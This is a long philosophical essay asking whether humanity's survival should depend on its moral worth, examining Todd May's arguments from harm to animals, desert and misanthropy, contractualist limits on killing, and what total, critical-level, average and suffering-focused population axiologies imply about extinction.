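# Should humanity's survival depend on its moral worth?

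## What it would mean for survival to depend on worth

Existential ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies whether human extinction would be good or bad, whether anyone could be right to cause or allow it, and what people alive now owe to those who might come later. The field is young. Torres explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that before the nineteenth century hardly anyone in the West believed humanity could die out, because Christians believed humanity had a lasting place in God's plan and most thinkers held that no link in the chain of living things could disappear. Many philosophers who now write about extinction assume it would be bad. Others think humanity's survival is good, permissible, or worth securing only if humanity behaves well enough.

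In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the American philosopher Todd May (2018) separated the title question from whether human beings deserve to die out, which he thought important but a matter of "different considerations". He tentatively answered that extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He meant tragedy in the theatrical sense, where Oedipus or Lear does serious wrong and the audience still feels for him as he falls. May argued that people cause animals more suffering than art and science can make up for, but that the end of art and science would still be a real loss.

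Six years later, May still separated whether humanity should go extinct from whether it deserves to. Writing for Literary Hub about his book *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), he suggested that it may be right for a species that cannot stop doing harm to have no future, and added that whether it deserves this "is another question". But the distinction is hard to maintain. In his Daily Philosophy review of the book, *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, Ian James Kidd picks out May's suggestion that extinction could be "a proper retribution", and retribution is entirely about desert. Kidd also quotes a passage in which May says that the world might be better off without a humanity that cannot mend its ways and, one sentence later, that the issue is "the justification of our continuing to be here". The first claim is about good and bad and the second is about right and wrong, so an argument for one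 is not yet an argument for the other.

### Five conditions and a prediction

A worth condition is a claim that humanity's survival is good, permissible, deserved or worth securing only if humanity meets some moral standard. At least five different claims fit this definition.

- *Goodness.* Survival is good only if humanity meets the standard. Someone holds this who expects a future full of factory farms to contain more misery than joy, and a future without them to be well worth having.
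- *Permissibility.* Continuing, which in practice means having children, is permissible only if humanity meets the standard. May, in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, compares humanity to a couple who somehow learn that their child will do irreparable harm, and who ought not to have the child however much they would love it.
- *Desert.* Humanity deserves to continue only if it meets the standard. A person who regards extinction as fitting punishment for the treatment of animals believes this, whether or not the future would go well.
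- *Priority.* Effort against extinction risk should rise and fall with how well humanity meets the standard. A foundation applies this condition when it moves money from asteroid detection to animal welfare because it expects later generations to be as cruel as this one.
- *Expansion.* Humanity should put off irreversible expansion until it meets the standard. A government might pay whatever asteroid defence costs and still forbid permanent settlements around other stars until people have worked out how to treat the creatures they would take along.

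Part of the trouble is that "worth" covers both the value of a thing and the merit of an agent, and a population can have one without the other. If blameless people lead wretched lives that will never improve, their survival may be bad even though they have done nothing to deserve an end. Survival can also be good despite a generation's guilt, if its grandchildren will be kind and happy.

The past also plays a different role in each sense. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats the goodness of survival as a comparison between possible worlds, or complete histories of everything, that share the actual past and differ in whether human beings die out by some chosen date. Every being that matters morally counts in the comparison, including animals. But past events such as the slave trade appear in both histories and cancel out.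 Past crimes therefore bear on the goodness of survival only as evidence of what people will do next, whereas they make up most of the case about what humanity deserves. Mogensen sets aside the further question of whether all of history, past and future, has been worth it, which Schopenhauer answered with a firm no.

The comparison also needs a definite alternative to extinction. If the threat had only narrowly failed to end humanity, the survivors might face ruin, and survival would look hardly better than extinction. Mogensen borrows a remedy from the philosophy of death. When a young woman steps absent-mindedly in front of a bus and dies, we measure her loss by the life she would have had without the accident, not by the few painful weeks she might have had if the bus had hit her a little less hard. Similarly, anyone asking whether survival is good should imagine the threat removed as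 completely as possible, with the rest of history unchanged.

None of the five conditions follows from another without an added premise. Moving from "survival would be bad" to "continuing would be wrong" requires consequentialism, the view that people must always do whatever makes the world best, or something close to it. Mogensen accepts that goodness has some bearing on what people ought to do but does not assume that nothing else does. Moving from desert to goodness requires the retributive idea that the world is better when the guilty suffer. The priority condition also needs a further premise. Mogensen observes that even someone sure that survival is good must ask how good it is before deciding how much weight to give extinction risk against other priorities. That is a claim about the value of the future, and it becomes a worth condition only if humanity's moral conduct largely determines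 that value. The priority condition also has no threshold, so a morally mediocre humanity would get a moderate effort to prevent its extinction. A person can accept the expansion condition and reject the other four, since humanity can wait to expand only if it survives.

People sometimes confuse all of these with the prediction that only wise civilisations will survive. Mogensen gives a version of it when summarising the philosopher Toby Ord: humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but does not yet have the wisdom, institutions or settlements in space it would need to live with that power for long. Ord infers that the present level of risk cannot last more than a few centuries, one way or another. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether foolish civilisations ought to perish, just as a doctor who predicts that a reckless patient will die young isn't saying that he should.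 The prediction does bear indirectly on goodness, because if only wise civilisations survive, a humanity that survives is more likely to be wise. But the wisdom that keeps a civilisation alive may be only caution, and a cautious tyranny could last a very long time.

### What counts as humanity

All these claims are about "humanity", a word that writers use in different senses. In the dictionary sense, it means all living human beings. On that definition, humanity goes extinct when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, tests the definition against cases in which the species carries on but something still seems to have ended. In one, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. In another, everyone alive loses the ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science.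 In a third, people keep all their abilities but live in unrelieved misery under a world dictatorship. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point of such survival was, and that those who campaign against extinction would take little comfort from hearing that a few people had survived.

Reactions like these lead some writers to define humanity by its abilities. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work shaped the study of these risks, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Under these definitions, humanity could outlive the last human being. If people copied their minds onto computers, or if artificial intelligence became conscious, humanity would survive as long as those minds went on making discoveries and enjoying their existence.

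Finneron-Burns does not accept this. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and she uses a distinction from Bernard Williams to explain why the bodies matter. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos who writes the music, but it matters to human beings that human beings write it. On her account, humanity ends in all the cases above, including the one with the happy machines, and intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than humans going extinct with nothing after them.

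Mogensen describes another option, which is to judge successors by how they come about. Someone who mainly wants to conserve what already exists will want descendants who resemble present people in mind and body, but someone who cares about which values govern the future may not mind how strange the descendants become, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". Humanity would then include any beings that emerge through changes that people could ratify, above all changes in values. It would include descendants who gave up cruelty because they came to understand what was wrong with it, but presumably not descendants whose outlook a dictator had engineered.

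What it means for survival to depend on worth varies with the definition of humanity. If humanity is a species, the question is whether *Homo sapiens* should continue, and a kinder successor is a rival. If humanity is any mind with human-like abilities, being replaced by the kinder successor is a way of surviving, so a critic who says that humanity should make room for something better may be recommending its survival. If successors count as human only when people could endorse them, the definition already includes part of the moral test. Torres warns that such differences can make agreement merely verbal, since two people may both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome its replacement. In the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres calls extinction "terminal" when the population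 falls to zero for good and leaves no successors, and "phyletic" when *Homo sapiens* turns into a new species.

Finneron-Burns's definition makes worth conditions hard to examine. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, then "humanity's survival is good only if people flourish" is true almost by default, because humanity cannot survive without flourishing. The definition also has the odd implication that humanity would be extinct if eight billion people were alive but miserable. Defining humanity as the species, or as the class of human-like minds, leaves welfare and conduct open, so we can ask whether humanity in a bad state should continue. The choice of definition often makes no practical difference. Mogensen notes that the sooner *Homo sapiens* ends, the more likely it is that humanity on any other definition would end at the same time, though this assumption is less safe if conscious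 machines arrive soon.

Human extinction is the end of humanity with no successors that count as human on the definition in use. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* points out that one can happen even if the species survives indefinitely, and Bostrom counts a small population barely subsisting in misery as an example. So the people most worried about such catastrophes already agree that survival alone is not enough. This does not commit them to the view that survival should depend on moral worth, because potential concerns what humanity could do, and a humanity that behaves badly may still be able to reform.

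How much that "could" matters depends on how we define existential catastrophe, which is unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not entirely clear and asks, among other things, whether it should be based on lost potential or lost expected value. If humanity could reform but almost certainly never will, its extinction would destroy enormous potential but perhaps no expected value. People who agree on every fact about such a humanity might still disagree about whether its extinction was a catastrophe, because they use different definitions.

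### Why "better without us" gives nobody permission

Even if the world would be better without human beings, it would not follow that anyone may bring this about. A miser's death might make a dozen deserving heirs better off, but none of them may hasten it. Writers who take the idea of a better, emptier world seriously tend to agree. Simon Knutsson, for example, thinks it fine to argue that people should stop having children or should not spend resources on the survival of the species, but considers it obvious that nobody should advocate or engage in violence.

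May's safeguard for people already alive is weaker than it looks. He says their case is very different from that of future people, because the living have much to lose by dying, while people who never exist have no lives to give up. But his reason is the suffering that a demand on the living would cause, and his main argument weighs suffering against other suffering. Unlike a right not to be killed, then, this safeguard depends on how much suffering is on each side.

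Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a firmer basis. On this theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and they can reject a principle only because of what it would do to someone. In earlier work, Finneron-Burns applied this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would end, people alive at the time would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological harm. She concluded that only the last two can count. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object, and the end of civilisation gives no one grounds to object apart from the harm it does to people.

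Killing people fails this test because anyone who would die against their will can reject a principle that allows it. Their objection is just as strong even though other human beings run slaughterhouses. Killing them would therefore still be prohibited even if humanity were judged to have little moral worth.

Failing to prevent an extinction is harder to judge, since prevention places burdens on people. The people whom a foreseeable disaster would kill have a strong objection to any principle that lets others ignore it, while those who would bear the burden of prevention have a much weaker objection unless that burden becomes severe. There is therefore a duty to prevent the disaster, owed to the people it would kill. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much later debate, thought extinction also mattered because of the people who would never exist. As Torres recounts, Parfit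 thought the difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity was far smaller than the difference between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone, because only the death of everyone cuts off all future people. Torres marks the disagreement by separating Going Extinct, the process with its deaths and suffering, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Finneron-Burns, as a contractualist, finds wrongs only in Going Extinct. The goodness condition is mostly about Being Extinct, which is one reason its supporters and the contractualists so easily end up arguing about different questions.

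If everyone freely chose to have no children, nobody would suffer anything against their will, and on Finneron-Burns's account the resulting extinction would not be wrong. In practice, the last generations might grow old with no one to look after them, and some people would grieve for a future they had wanted, so a contractualist would have to weigh those burdens against the burden of having children one does not want. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Some critics of Finneron-Burns have also argued that contractualism itself allows possible people to have a claim to exist, in which case universal childlessness could wrong them. But such a claim would seem to count against any couple who prefer to stay childless, which is a serious drawback for the theory.

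Animals raise a further difficulty, because the contractualist test considers only objections that people could reasonably make, while May's case for the permissibility condition rests on harm to creatures that cannot object to anything. If the theory let someone object on their behalf, that person might reasonably reject a principle that permits people to go on having children, at least while those children can be expected to live as their parents do. Contractualism would still forbid killing, but it would less clearly permit people to keep having children.

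The idea that humanity deserves to end raises separate difficulties. Only wrongdoers can deserve punishment, but infants have done nothing wrong, and the people who would never be born if humanity stopped having children haven't either. It is also not obvious that guilt calls for extinction. Kidd wonders what May would make of the thought that humanity should stay around to repair some of the damage it has done.

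## Humanity's record of guilt and harm

People who hold humanity's past against it usually make one of two arguments, and often both. The argument from desert is that humanity is guilty and should get what it deserves. The argument from harm is that humans cause so much suffering that the world would be better if they died out, whether or not anyone is to blame. The first depends on who did what and whether they knew better, and the second depends on whether the suffering will continue.

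### Sodom and the last murderer

In Genesis 18, God has heard an outcry against the city of Sodom and is going down to see whether it is as wicked as reported. Abraham asks whether he will destroy the innocent along with the guilty. God agrees to spare the whole city if it has fifty innocent people, and Abraham bargains him down in stages to ten. In the next chapter, God still destroys Sodom.

When Abraham bargains with God over Sodom, he objects that it would be unjust to kill innocent people for what their neighbours did. He never claims that the city has earned its survival. The bargaining settles how many innocent people it takes to protect everybody else. If God had found ten, the guilty people in Sodom would also have survived, even though they didn't deserve to.

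The standard for sparing Sodom also depends on the translation. The Jewish Publication Society version on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, uses "innocent", while the American Catholic bishops' version, USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 18*, uses "righteous". Any city has more than ten innocent people if babies count, so on the first reading both humanity and Sodom would pass easily. Since Sodom is destroyed anyway, the story seems either to leave children out of the count or to require more than harmlessness. The charge against the city is also unclear. According to the bishops' notes, the outcry comes from victims of injustice and violence, but later prophets variously blame Sodom for social injustice, disregard for the poor and general immorality.

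A remark by Kant looks more like a true worth condition. In *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, William Hastie's Victorian translation of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant writes that "if Justice and Righteousness perish, human life would no longer have any value". *Kant on the Price of Justice Foregone* (Harper's, 2007) gives the German text with a freer translation, in which Kant asks "what value remains for the human beings left living on earth". Out of context, this sounds like the claim that an unjust humanity might as well not exist.

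In context, Kant is attacking the idea that a state may let a criminal off because everyone else would benefit. His example is a condemned man whom doctors offer to spare if he survives their dangerous experiments. Kant thinks any court would reject the offer with scorn, since justice that can be traded for an advantage is no longer justice. He does not say in this passage how many crimes a species can commit before it ought to end.

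Two cases a little further on bear more directly on collective guilt. In the first, the people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Kant insists that they first execute the last murderer in prison, because otherwise the blood-guilt stays with the whole people, as if they had taken part in the murder. In the second, a murder has so many accomplices that executing them all would leave the state almost without subjects. Kant, one of the sternest defenders of retribution in philosophy, allows an exception here. The sovereign may deport the accomplices instead, because a state should not dissolve itself and return its people to a condition without public justice.

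Kant thought human existence needed more than contentment to be worth much. *The Flies of Summer* (2020), an article on his political thought, quotes him asking whether it would have been just as good to fill Tahiti with happy sheep and cattle as with people who merely enjoy themselves. But the article presents his ideal political community as an enduring partnership for the liberation of humanity. Such a partnership needs people to carry it on, so on this view a humanity that falls short still has work to do.

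### Does humanity deserve to end?

The modern argument is about the whole human species instead of a city. In his Daily Philosophy review, Kidd asks whether the retribution May has in mind would be for what the novelist J. M. Coetzee called "crimes of stupefying proportions" against animals. The argument has three premises.

1. Humanity as a whole can bear guilt for what human beings have done.
2. Its guilt is extremely grave.
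3. Coming to an end is a fitting response to guilt that grave.

The trouble with the first premise is that some people have done far more harm than others. Kidd notes that the industrial abuse of animals and the destruction of nature are worst in the rich societies of the Global North. A family that keeps four goats in Mali has no part in an American poultry plant. In a podcast interview, ASLE's *Should Humans Go Extinct?*, May himself raises the question of who the "we" in his book's title is. According to Kidd, May answers in the book that poorer countries are picking up the same habits, and that the United States and societies like it are "the terminus toward which other countries are moving". That forecast may well be right, and it supports the argument from harm, but not the argument from desert, because nobody deserves punishment for what they would do if they were richer.

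Groups can bear guilt that their members don't share equally. A company can be guilty of poisoning a river even though its receptionist did nothing wrong. But a company has a board that can hear complaints and order the pumping to stop, and humanity has no such body. Kant's island example suggests a better argument, that people share the guilt for a wrong if they could have stopped or punished it and didn't. By that standard, most adults in a democracy with factory farms would be guilty, but not infants, people too poor to buy other food, or anyone who died before such farms existed. The first premise therefore shows at most that an enormous number of people are guilty, not that the species as a whole is.

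The second premise is much easier to defend. A fox that kills every hen in the coop isn't guilty, because it doesn't know it is doing wrong, whereas people know what happens in slaughterhouses or choose not to find out. Kidd draws here on the philosopher David E. Cooper, whose book *Animals and Misanthropy* lists bad faith and wilful ignorance among humanity's failings. Only creatures that can reflect on themselves and feel guilt are capable of bad faith. Kidd adds that it takes reason, teamwork and even camaraderie to organise cruelty on a large scale, so the abilities that May most admires in human beings make the charge against them worse. People also rescue and love animals, but this doesn't remove their guilt for the harm they do, just as saving a hundred patients wouldn't excuse a surgeon who murdered one.

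The argument fails at the third premise. Humanity could end because something kills everyone or because people stop having children. Killing everyone would kill infants along with the guilty, which is the objection Abraham raised. Kant requires a court to find a person guilty before it considers what good the punishment might do, and he rejects hereditary slavery for conquered peoples on the ground that guilt "cannot be inherited".

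If people stop having children, it is hard to see how this would punish the guilty. They would live out their lives and die as they would have anyway, though perhaps they would lose something by having no descendants. May discusses *Children of Men*, the P. D. James novel in which humanity mysteriously becomes infertile, and the last decades of that scenario are miserable. But a seventy-year-old who owns a chain of slaughterhouses would die long before the towns emptied, and the misery would fall hardest on the youngest people alive, who have done the least harm.

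Someone who argues that humanity deserves to end could describe that end as disqualification rather than punishment. When a court takes away a dangerous driver's licence, it may only want to protect other people on the road. Humanity might have forfeited its claim to continue in much the same way. But this justifies ending humanity by the danger it poses, so it is an argument from harm rather than from desert.

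Guilt may even be a reason for survival if, as Kidd thinks, people should stay to repair some of the damage. Someone who burns down a neighbour's barn owes the neighbour a new one, and must stay alive to build it. A blogger makes the point more strongly in Delight Springs' *Should We Go Extinct?* (2026), calling self-inflicted extinction "an awful abrogation of responsibility" and suggesting that we owe it to the future of life to clean up our mess.

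This argument has limits. Nobody can repay a pig that is already dead, and Kidd himself observes that people are more eager to cause damage than to repair it. People not yet born, who have inherited no guilt, would also do most of the repairing. They might still owe something, as a person who inherits a stolen painting ought to return it despite having stolen nothing. But a duty to repair gives humanity a reason to continue existing only while it repairs more than it destroys, and only until the repairs are finished.

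### Misanthropy without extinction

Most philosophers who now defend misanthropy accept most of the moral case against humanity but reject the conclusion that it should not survive. They use "misanthropy" to mean a negative moral judgment of humanity's collective conduct, which someone can hold while being fond of nearly everyone they meet.

Cooper reaches the verdict by describing clusters of failings, such as greed, hatred and mindlessness, and documenting how entrenched they are in human habits and cultures. He doesn't weigh human happiness against animal misery. As Kidd explains, anyone can see that needless suffering is wrong without comparing it with something else. This makes Cooper's verdict hard to rebut, since no amount of human achievement would count against it. But the verdict also can't settle whether the world would be better without humanity, because that question requires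 a comparison. A person could accept that humanity has all these failings and still think that its extinction would be a disaster.

In *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, Svoboda (2022) defends what he calls cognitivist misanthropy, a judgment about humanity that need not involve hatred. He argues that it is morally permissible and compatible with a broad range of moral reasons for action. That seems right, since a doctor with a very low opinion of humanity has the same reason as any other doctor to treat a sick child.

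In *Philosophical Misanthropy*, Kidd places calls for human extinction at the extreme end of the practical responses to misanthropy. His example is the Voluntary Human Extinction movement, which wants people to stop reproducing. Cooper dismisses such proposals as nihilistic, too radical and unrealistic. Kidd's review of May describes four other ways of living with a misanthropic view of humanity. Two take their names from Kant. The Enemy of Mankind is violent and calls human beings a cancer, while the Fugitive from Mankind permanently withdraws from ordinary human life. The Activist works for lasting improvement in how humanity behaves. The Quietist tries to live decently without getting too entangled in a corrupt world, for example by going vegan and keeping a small carbon footprint.

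Kidd finds May torn between activism, quietism and the wish for humanity to disappear, and calls this a "misanthropic predicament". It is painful because these are ways of living, and nobody can live all three. A woman who spends thirty years campaigning for laws to protect hens is betting that people can change, while someone who thinks humanity should disappear is betting that they can't. Kidd writes, "Our failings are certain. Our potential for betterment is not." The verdict on humanity is about what it has become so far, so we can't use it to decide which bet to make.

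### May's case from harm

The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor once suggested that the rest of life on Earth would greet the end of humanity with "Good riddance". May looks more closely at what would be lost, arguing that human beings bring things into the world that other animals can't, or can't to nearly the same degree. Dogs and cats are happy too, but people can also enjoy finishing a project or looking forward to a holiday. They make art, do science and decide what sort of life to lead. May also thinks that most people's lives are well worth living, and disagrees with the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that it is better never to have been born.

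May argues that people take part in art and science because they find them good, so the world would lose something good if humanity died out, even though nobody would be left to miss it. He accepts that this is a human point of view, but whether extinction would be a tragedy is also a human question, since only human beings do philosophy.

May weighs these goods against the suffering that people cause. He includes deforestation, climate change and experiments on animals, but spends most time on factory farming. He estimates that the United States slaughters roughly 130 million pigs, 32 million cows and eight billion chickens a year. He quotes an animal welfare group, which says that farms take piglets from their mothers after three or four weeks, keep them in crowded concrete pens and often castrate the males without pain relief. More than a million pigs die each year on the way to slaughter.

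May estimates that an American who eats meat for 65 years eats nearly 22 pigs, 1,560 chickens and 65 cows. The figure for cows can't be right, because 32 million cows a year is only about one for every ten Americans, or roughly six in a lifetime. The mistake hardly affects his argument, since chickens make up about 98 per cent of the animals he counts. The harm Americans do by eating meat therefore depends largely on how bad life is for a factory-farmed chicken.

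May thinks the suffering overwhelms the goods unless there is a "profound moral gap" between human beings and other animals. His figures come to 24 chickens per American per year. A chicken raised for meat lives for six or seven weeks, so each year of an American's life corresponds to about three years of chicken life. If a year of a chicken's misery is bad enough to cancel a third of the good in a typical human year, the suffering equals the goods. Many people would put the chicken's misery far lower than that, and some would put it higher. Counting pigs, laying hens, fish and ruined habitats would strengthen the case against humanity. May's conclusion is quite plausible on this rough estimate, but the suffering doesn't outweigh the goods as clearly as he claims, and a moderate moral gap might be enough to reverse the conclusion.

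May tries to show how little art matters compared with human life by asking how many lives it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare. He thinks even one innocent life would be too many. But most people also think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save five others, and they don't conclude that one life is worth more than five. So the example may show only that people object to killing, whatever the benefit.

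His other example avoids this problem. If first responders at the Louvre could save either several people or the art, hardly anyone would choose the art. In Humanist Canada's *An Interview with Daniel Dacombe and Todd May*, he replaces the people with millions of animals and suggests that at some point we would favour the animals. He admits that he becomes less willing to sacrifice Shakespeare when he gets to *King Lear*. But extinction would destroy much more than the art in a museum. It would also prevent all the ordinary happiness of the people who would otherwise have lived, which is probably worth more than all the paintings.

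The last step is that human beings need some justification for continuing if the suffering doesn't fall. May has always hedged on this point. In his Lit Hub essay he calls the plight of a species that can't stop doing harm a "moral hanging", but he stresses that humanity only "might" be in that position. The book doesn't give a final answer. Kidd reads it as arguing that humanity should go extinct if it carries on as it is, but not if it manages to become fairer and more sustainable. May told Humanist Canada that he wanted to open up the question. He also said that his 2018 essay had brought him days of hate mail, most of it suggesting that he should go extinct himself.

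### Would reform or a smaller population be enough?

In 2018, May saw no reason to expect these practices to diminish, and wrote that stopping the wrong would probably require eliminating the species. *Against Human Extinction* (2018), published within the month in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, attacked this view. It points out that humans have existed for about 200,000 years, while industrial animal farming began within living memory. It seems very odd to think that people could more easily stop existing than stop running factory farms. The article also cites Jacy Reese's book *The End of Animal Farming* for the claim that people could end the slaughter of animals within a few hundred years.

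This is a convincing objection to extinction as a remedy. Voluntary extinction would require practically everyone on Earth to stop having children, whereas a majority in one parliament can ban a type of cage. But the objection doesn't show that the future will be good. People could have treated animals better at any time, and Kidd notes that the Chinese thinker Zhuangzi was already criticising human conduct more than two thousand years ago. At the present rate, the United States would slaughter about 1.6 trillion chickens over the next two centuries. Whether reform would make up for that depends on how likely reform is and how long the better period afterwards would last.

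May has since moved much closer to his critics. His later summary of the book describes the necessary reforms as difficult but possible. He says closing factory farms would hurt people who can afford only cheap meat, unless governments also addressed poverty. He would slow deforestation by slowing population growth, and he thinks the most effective way to do that is to give women better access to education and jobs. That would mean changing customs in other cultures without simply imposing the change from outside.

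May has some sympathy with the idea that a much smaller humanity might be the answer because it would do less damage, but he worries that the population would grow back. According to Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of his book *Should We Go Extinct?*, he argues that even small, scattered communities would eventually find one another and grow to today's unsustainable numbers. This is hard to square with his own view of education and jobs for women. If those reliably lower birth rates, a small population that kept them in place would have no particular reason to grow so large.

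A more serious problem with the proposal is that cutting the population by nine-tenths would also remove about nine-tenths of human happiness. If the average person's life does more harm than good, a smaller humanity would still do more harm than good, though the net harm would be less. The proposal might still work because some of the goods on May's list don't shrink with the population. Eight hundred million people could enjoy *King Lear* as much as eight billion do, and a mathematical proof is no less true when fewer people understand it. But eight hundred million people who ate like Americans would still eat about 19 billion chickens a year, more than twice the number May says the United States slaughters now. So changing what people eat matters at least as much as reducing their number.

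### Animals in the wild

If humanity disappeared, factory farming would end, but animals would go on starving, freezing and eating one another. May concedes that nature is no "Valhalla of peace and harmony" but replies that no other species preys on its fellow creatures as deeply or as widely as human beings do. This shows that humans are the worst offender, but not that a world without people would contain less suffering, which the argument from harm requires.

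Animal suffering might even increase if humans disappeared. According to the post *Editing wild animals is underexplored in What We Owe the Future*, the writer Brian Tomasik explored the idea in 2016 that people should encourage the loss of wild habitats because most wild animals have more bad experiences than good ones. If he is right, most of the animals in a forest that grew back over an abandoned city would have lives not worth living, and deforestation, which May counts against humanity, would count in its favor.

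Tomasik's premise is very hard to check. Many animals produce hundreds or thousands of young, most of which die almost immediately, and nobody knows how much a newly hatched fish can feel. Another difficulty raised in the post is that the same reasoning seems to apply to people. If war or disease made most lives in some region miserable, it would be monstrous to respond by shrinking the region or its population.

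May also has an answer, though he doesn't offer it as one. In the Lit Hub essay he describes driving through the North Carolina mountains in autumn and feeling that the whole ecosystem was good in itself, apart from anyone who saw it and any creature that lived in it. If he is right, a recovering forest might be worth having even if the animals in it suffered. But May would then have to explain how an ecosystem's worth compares with the suffering inside it, and his case against humanity rests on taking animal suffering very seriously.

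Farmed chickens would stop suffering if people disappeared, whatever happened in the wild, but they would also stop suffering if people closed the farms. Suffering in the wild is different because people are the only animals that could ever set out to reduce it. They have barely begun to try and might make it worse, but if they died out, nobody would be left to try.

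## How good the future must be for survival to be worth securing

May weighs the harm that people do today against the good they do. But whether survival is good depends on everything that happens from now on. Nobody knows what that will be, so philosophers usually ask about the expected value of the future. To calculate it, we multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. If extinction counts as zero, survival is good in expectation when the sum is above zero.

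People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the future's expected value, because they hold different population axiologies, or theories of when one population is better than another. These theories differ over how much value a happy life adds to the world and how much a miserable one takes away. Mogensen examines what the main ones imply about human extinction.

### Totals, critical levels and averages

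Total utilitarians consider one world better than another if the total welfare of everyone who ever lives is greater. A life counts as positive if it contains more good than bad, and negative if it contains more bad than good. Extinction looks terrible on this view if future lives are good on average, because there could be so many of them. Survival would be bad if it brought about more misery than happiness, or if humanity crowded out something better.

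It is easy to overlook that humans crowd out other animals. Mogensen cites an estimate that the populations of land vertebrate species have shrunk by 28 per cent on average over forty years. Suppose that ten billion people each have a welfare of 50, and that without them the world would contain ten trillion more small animals with a welfare of 0.1 each. The people's total welfare is 500 billion and the additional animals' is a trillion, so a total utilitarian has to prefer the world without people. This is a version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

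Some total utilitarians avoid this conclusion by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding and one for lower goods such as comfort. They compare the higher scores first and use the lower ones only to break ties, so one good human life matters more than any number of contented mouse lives, or any number of lives that are bad only on the lower scale. Mogensen suggests that this could weaken May's argument if the lives of farmed chickens are only slightly worse than nothing. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk don't think chickens raised for meat suffer on a large scale, since they have plenty of food and water and only about 5 per cent die before slaughter, but other writers think no farm animal has a more wretched life. The two-score theory goes too far, at least in its simplest form, because if physical pain counts only on the lower scale, no amount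 of torture could outweigh one person's slightly better grasp of algebra.

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's welfare before adding up the total. If the critical level is 10, a life at 30 adds 20 to the world's value and a life at 4 subtracts 6, even though that life is worth living. A vast population of barely good lives is then very bad, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. But most wild animals probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid that conclusion, so the world would be better without them. The destruction of wildlife, which May counts against humanity, would then hardly count against it.

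Survival would be bad for a critical-level utilitarian if people filled the future with lives that were very short or contained little good. Mogensen uses the economist Robin Hanson's example of an economy run by software copies of human brains, where copies that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. If each copy enjoyed its short life, a total utilitarian might be delighted with this future, but a critical-level utilitarian would consider it a catastrophe. Some critical-level utilitarians would lower the level for simpler creatures, down to zero for any species that lives only in the present. But this would bring back the repugnant conclusion, because a large enough number of ants would be better than any given number of flourishing people.

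Average utilitarians judge the world by the average welfare of every being who ever lives. On this view, a new life improves the world if it is better than the average of all the others. Nearly every creature with feelings that has ever lived on Earth was a wild animal, so the average so far depends mostly on their welfare. If it were -5, adding people at -1 would raise it, and survival would be good even if nobody in the future had a life worth living. If it were high, survival would be bad unless future lives were even better on average.

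Parfit made the same point with a story about sadistic tyrants who torment almost everyone and truthfully promise to torment the next generation slightly less. On the averaging view, their victims would improve the world by having children. Most philosophers find this absurd. However, when Mogensen and colleagues showed non-philosophers concrete examples of such populations, the participants tended to judge that adding unhappy people was good if it raised the average. The averaging view also makes the value of human survival depend on how happy the dinosaurs were and how happy the inhabitants of distant planets are, if there are any. Neither should affect whether we deflect an asteroid, which seems a good reason to give the view little weight.

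### Theories that give priority to suffering

Negative utilitarians think the better world is the one with less suffering, and they count nothing else. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian ought to welcome a weapon that could kill all human beings instantly and painlessly, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before they died. Mogensen points out that negative utilitarians want to minimise the suffering of all creatures, so the objection needs a further argument to show that removing humans would do that. On this view, humanity's survival would be bad if people caused more suffering than they prevented, however much joy came with it, and good if they eventually relieved more suffering among wild animals than they caused everywhere else.

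Prioritarians count both happiness and suffering but give more weight to benefits the worse off someone is. A life at -10 therefore outweighs a life at +10, and a future that contained equal numbers of each would be bad. Some egalitarians have a more pessimistic argument. If every inequality between two people is bad in itself, and more births create more inequalities, then it would be best for equality if nobody else were born. Suppose that one person is at 10 and another is at 20. If 998 more people are born at 20, the number of unequal pairs grows from 1 to 999. But there are also 498,501 pairs of equals, and an egalitarian who values equality for its own sake could say that the world has become much more equal. Even egalitarians who reject this reply usually care about welfare too, so they would rarely decide the question on inequality alone.

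Many people believe that it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to imply that humanity's survival would be bad, because some of the billions of future people will certainly be miserable, and the happiness of the others can't make up for that if creating happy people isn't good. Mogensen thinks this argument fails, and uses three possible worlds to show why. The numbers are lifetime welfare.

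| World | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

Beom-seok's life in Unequal is worth living, so the asymmetry implies that Unequal is not worse than Alone. Equal is better than Unequal, because the same two people have more wellbeing in total, evenly divided. So Equal can't be worse than Alone either. Yet moving from Alone to Equal makes Afryea worse off, which is bad, and adds a decent life, which is supposed to be neutral. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry must therefore reject an assumption of the argument against survival, that a bad thing and a neutral thing always add up to something bad.

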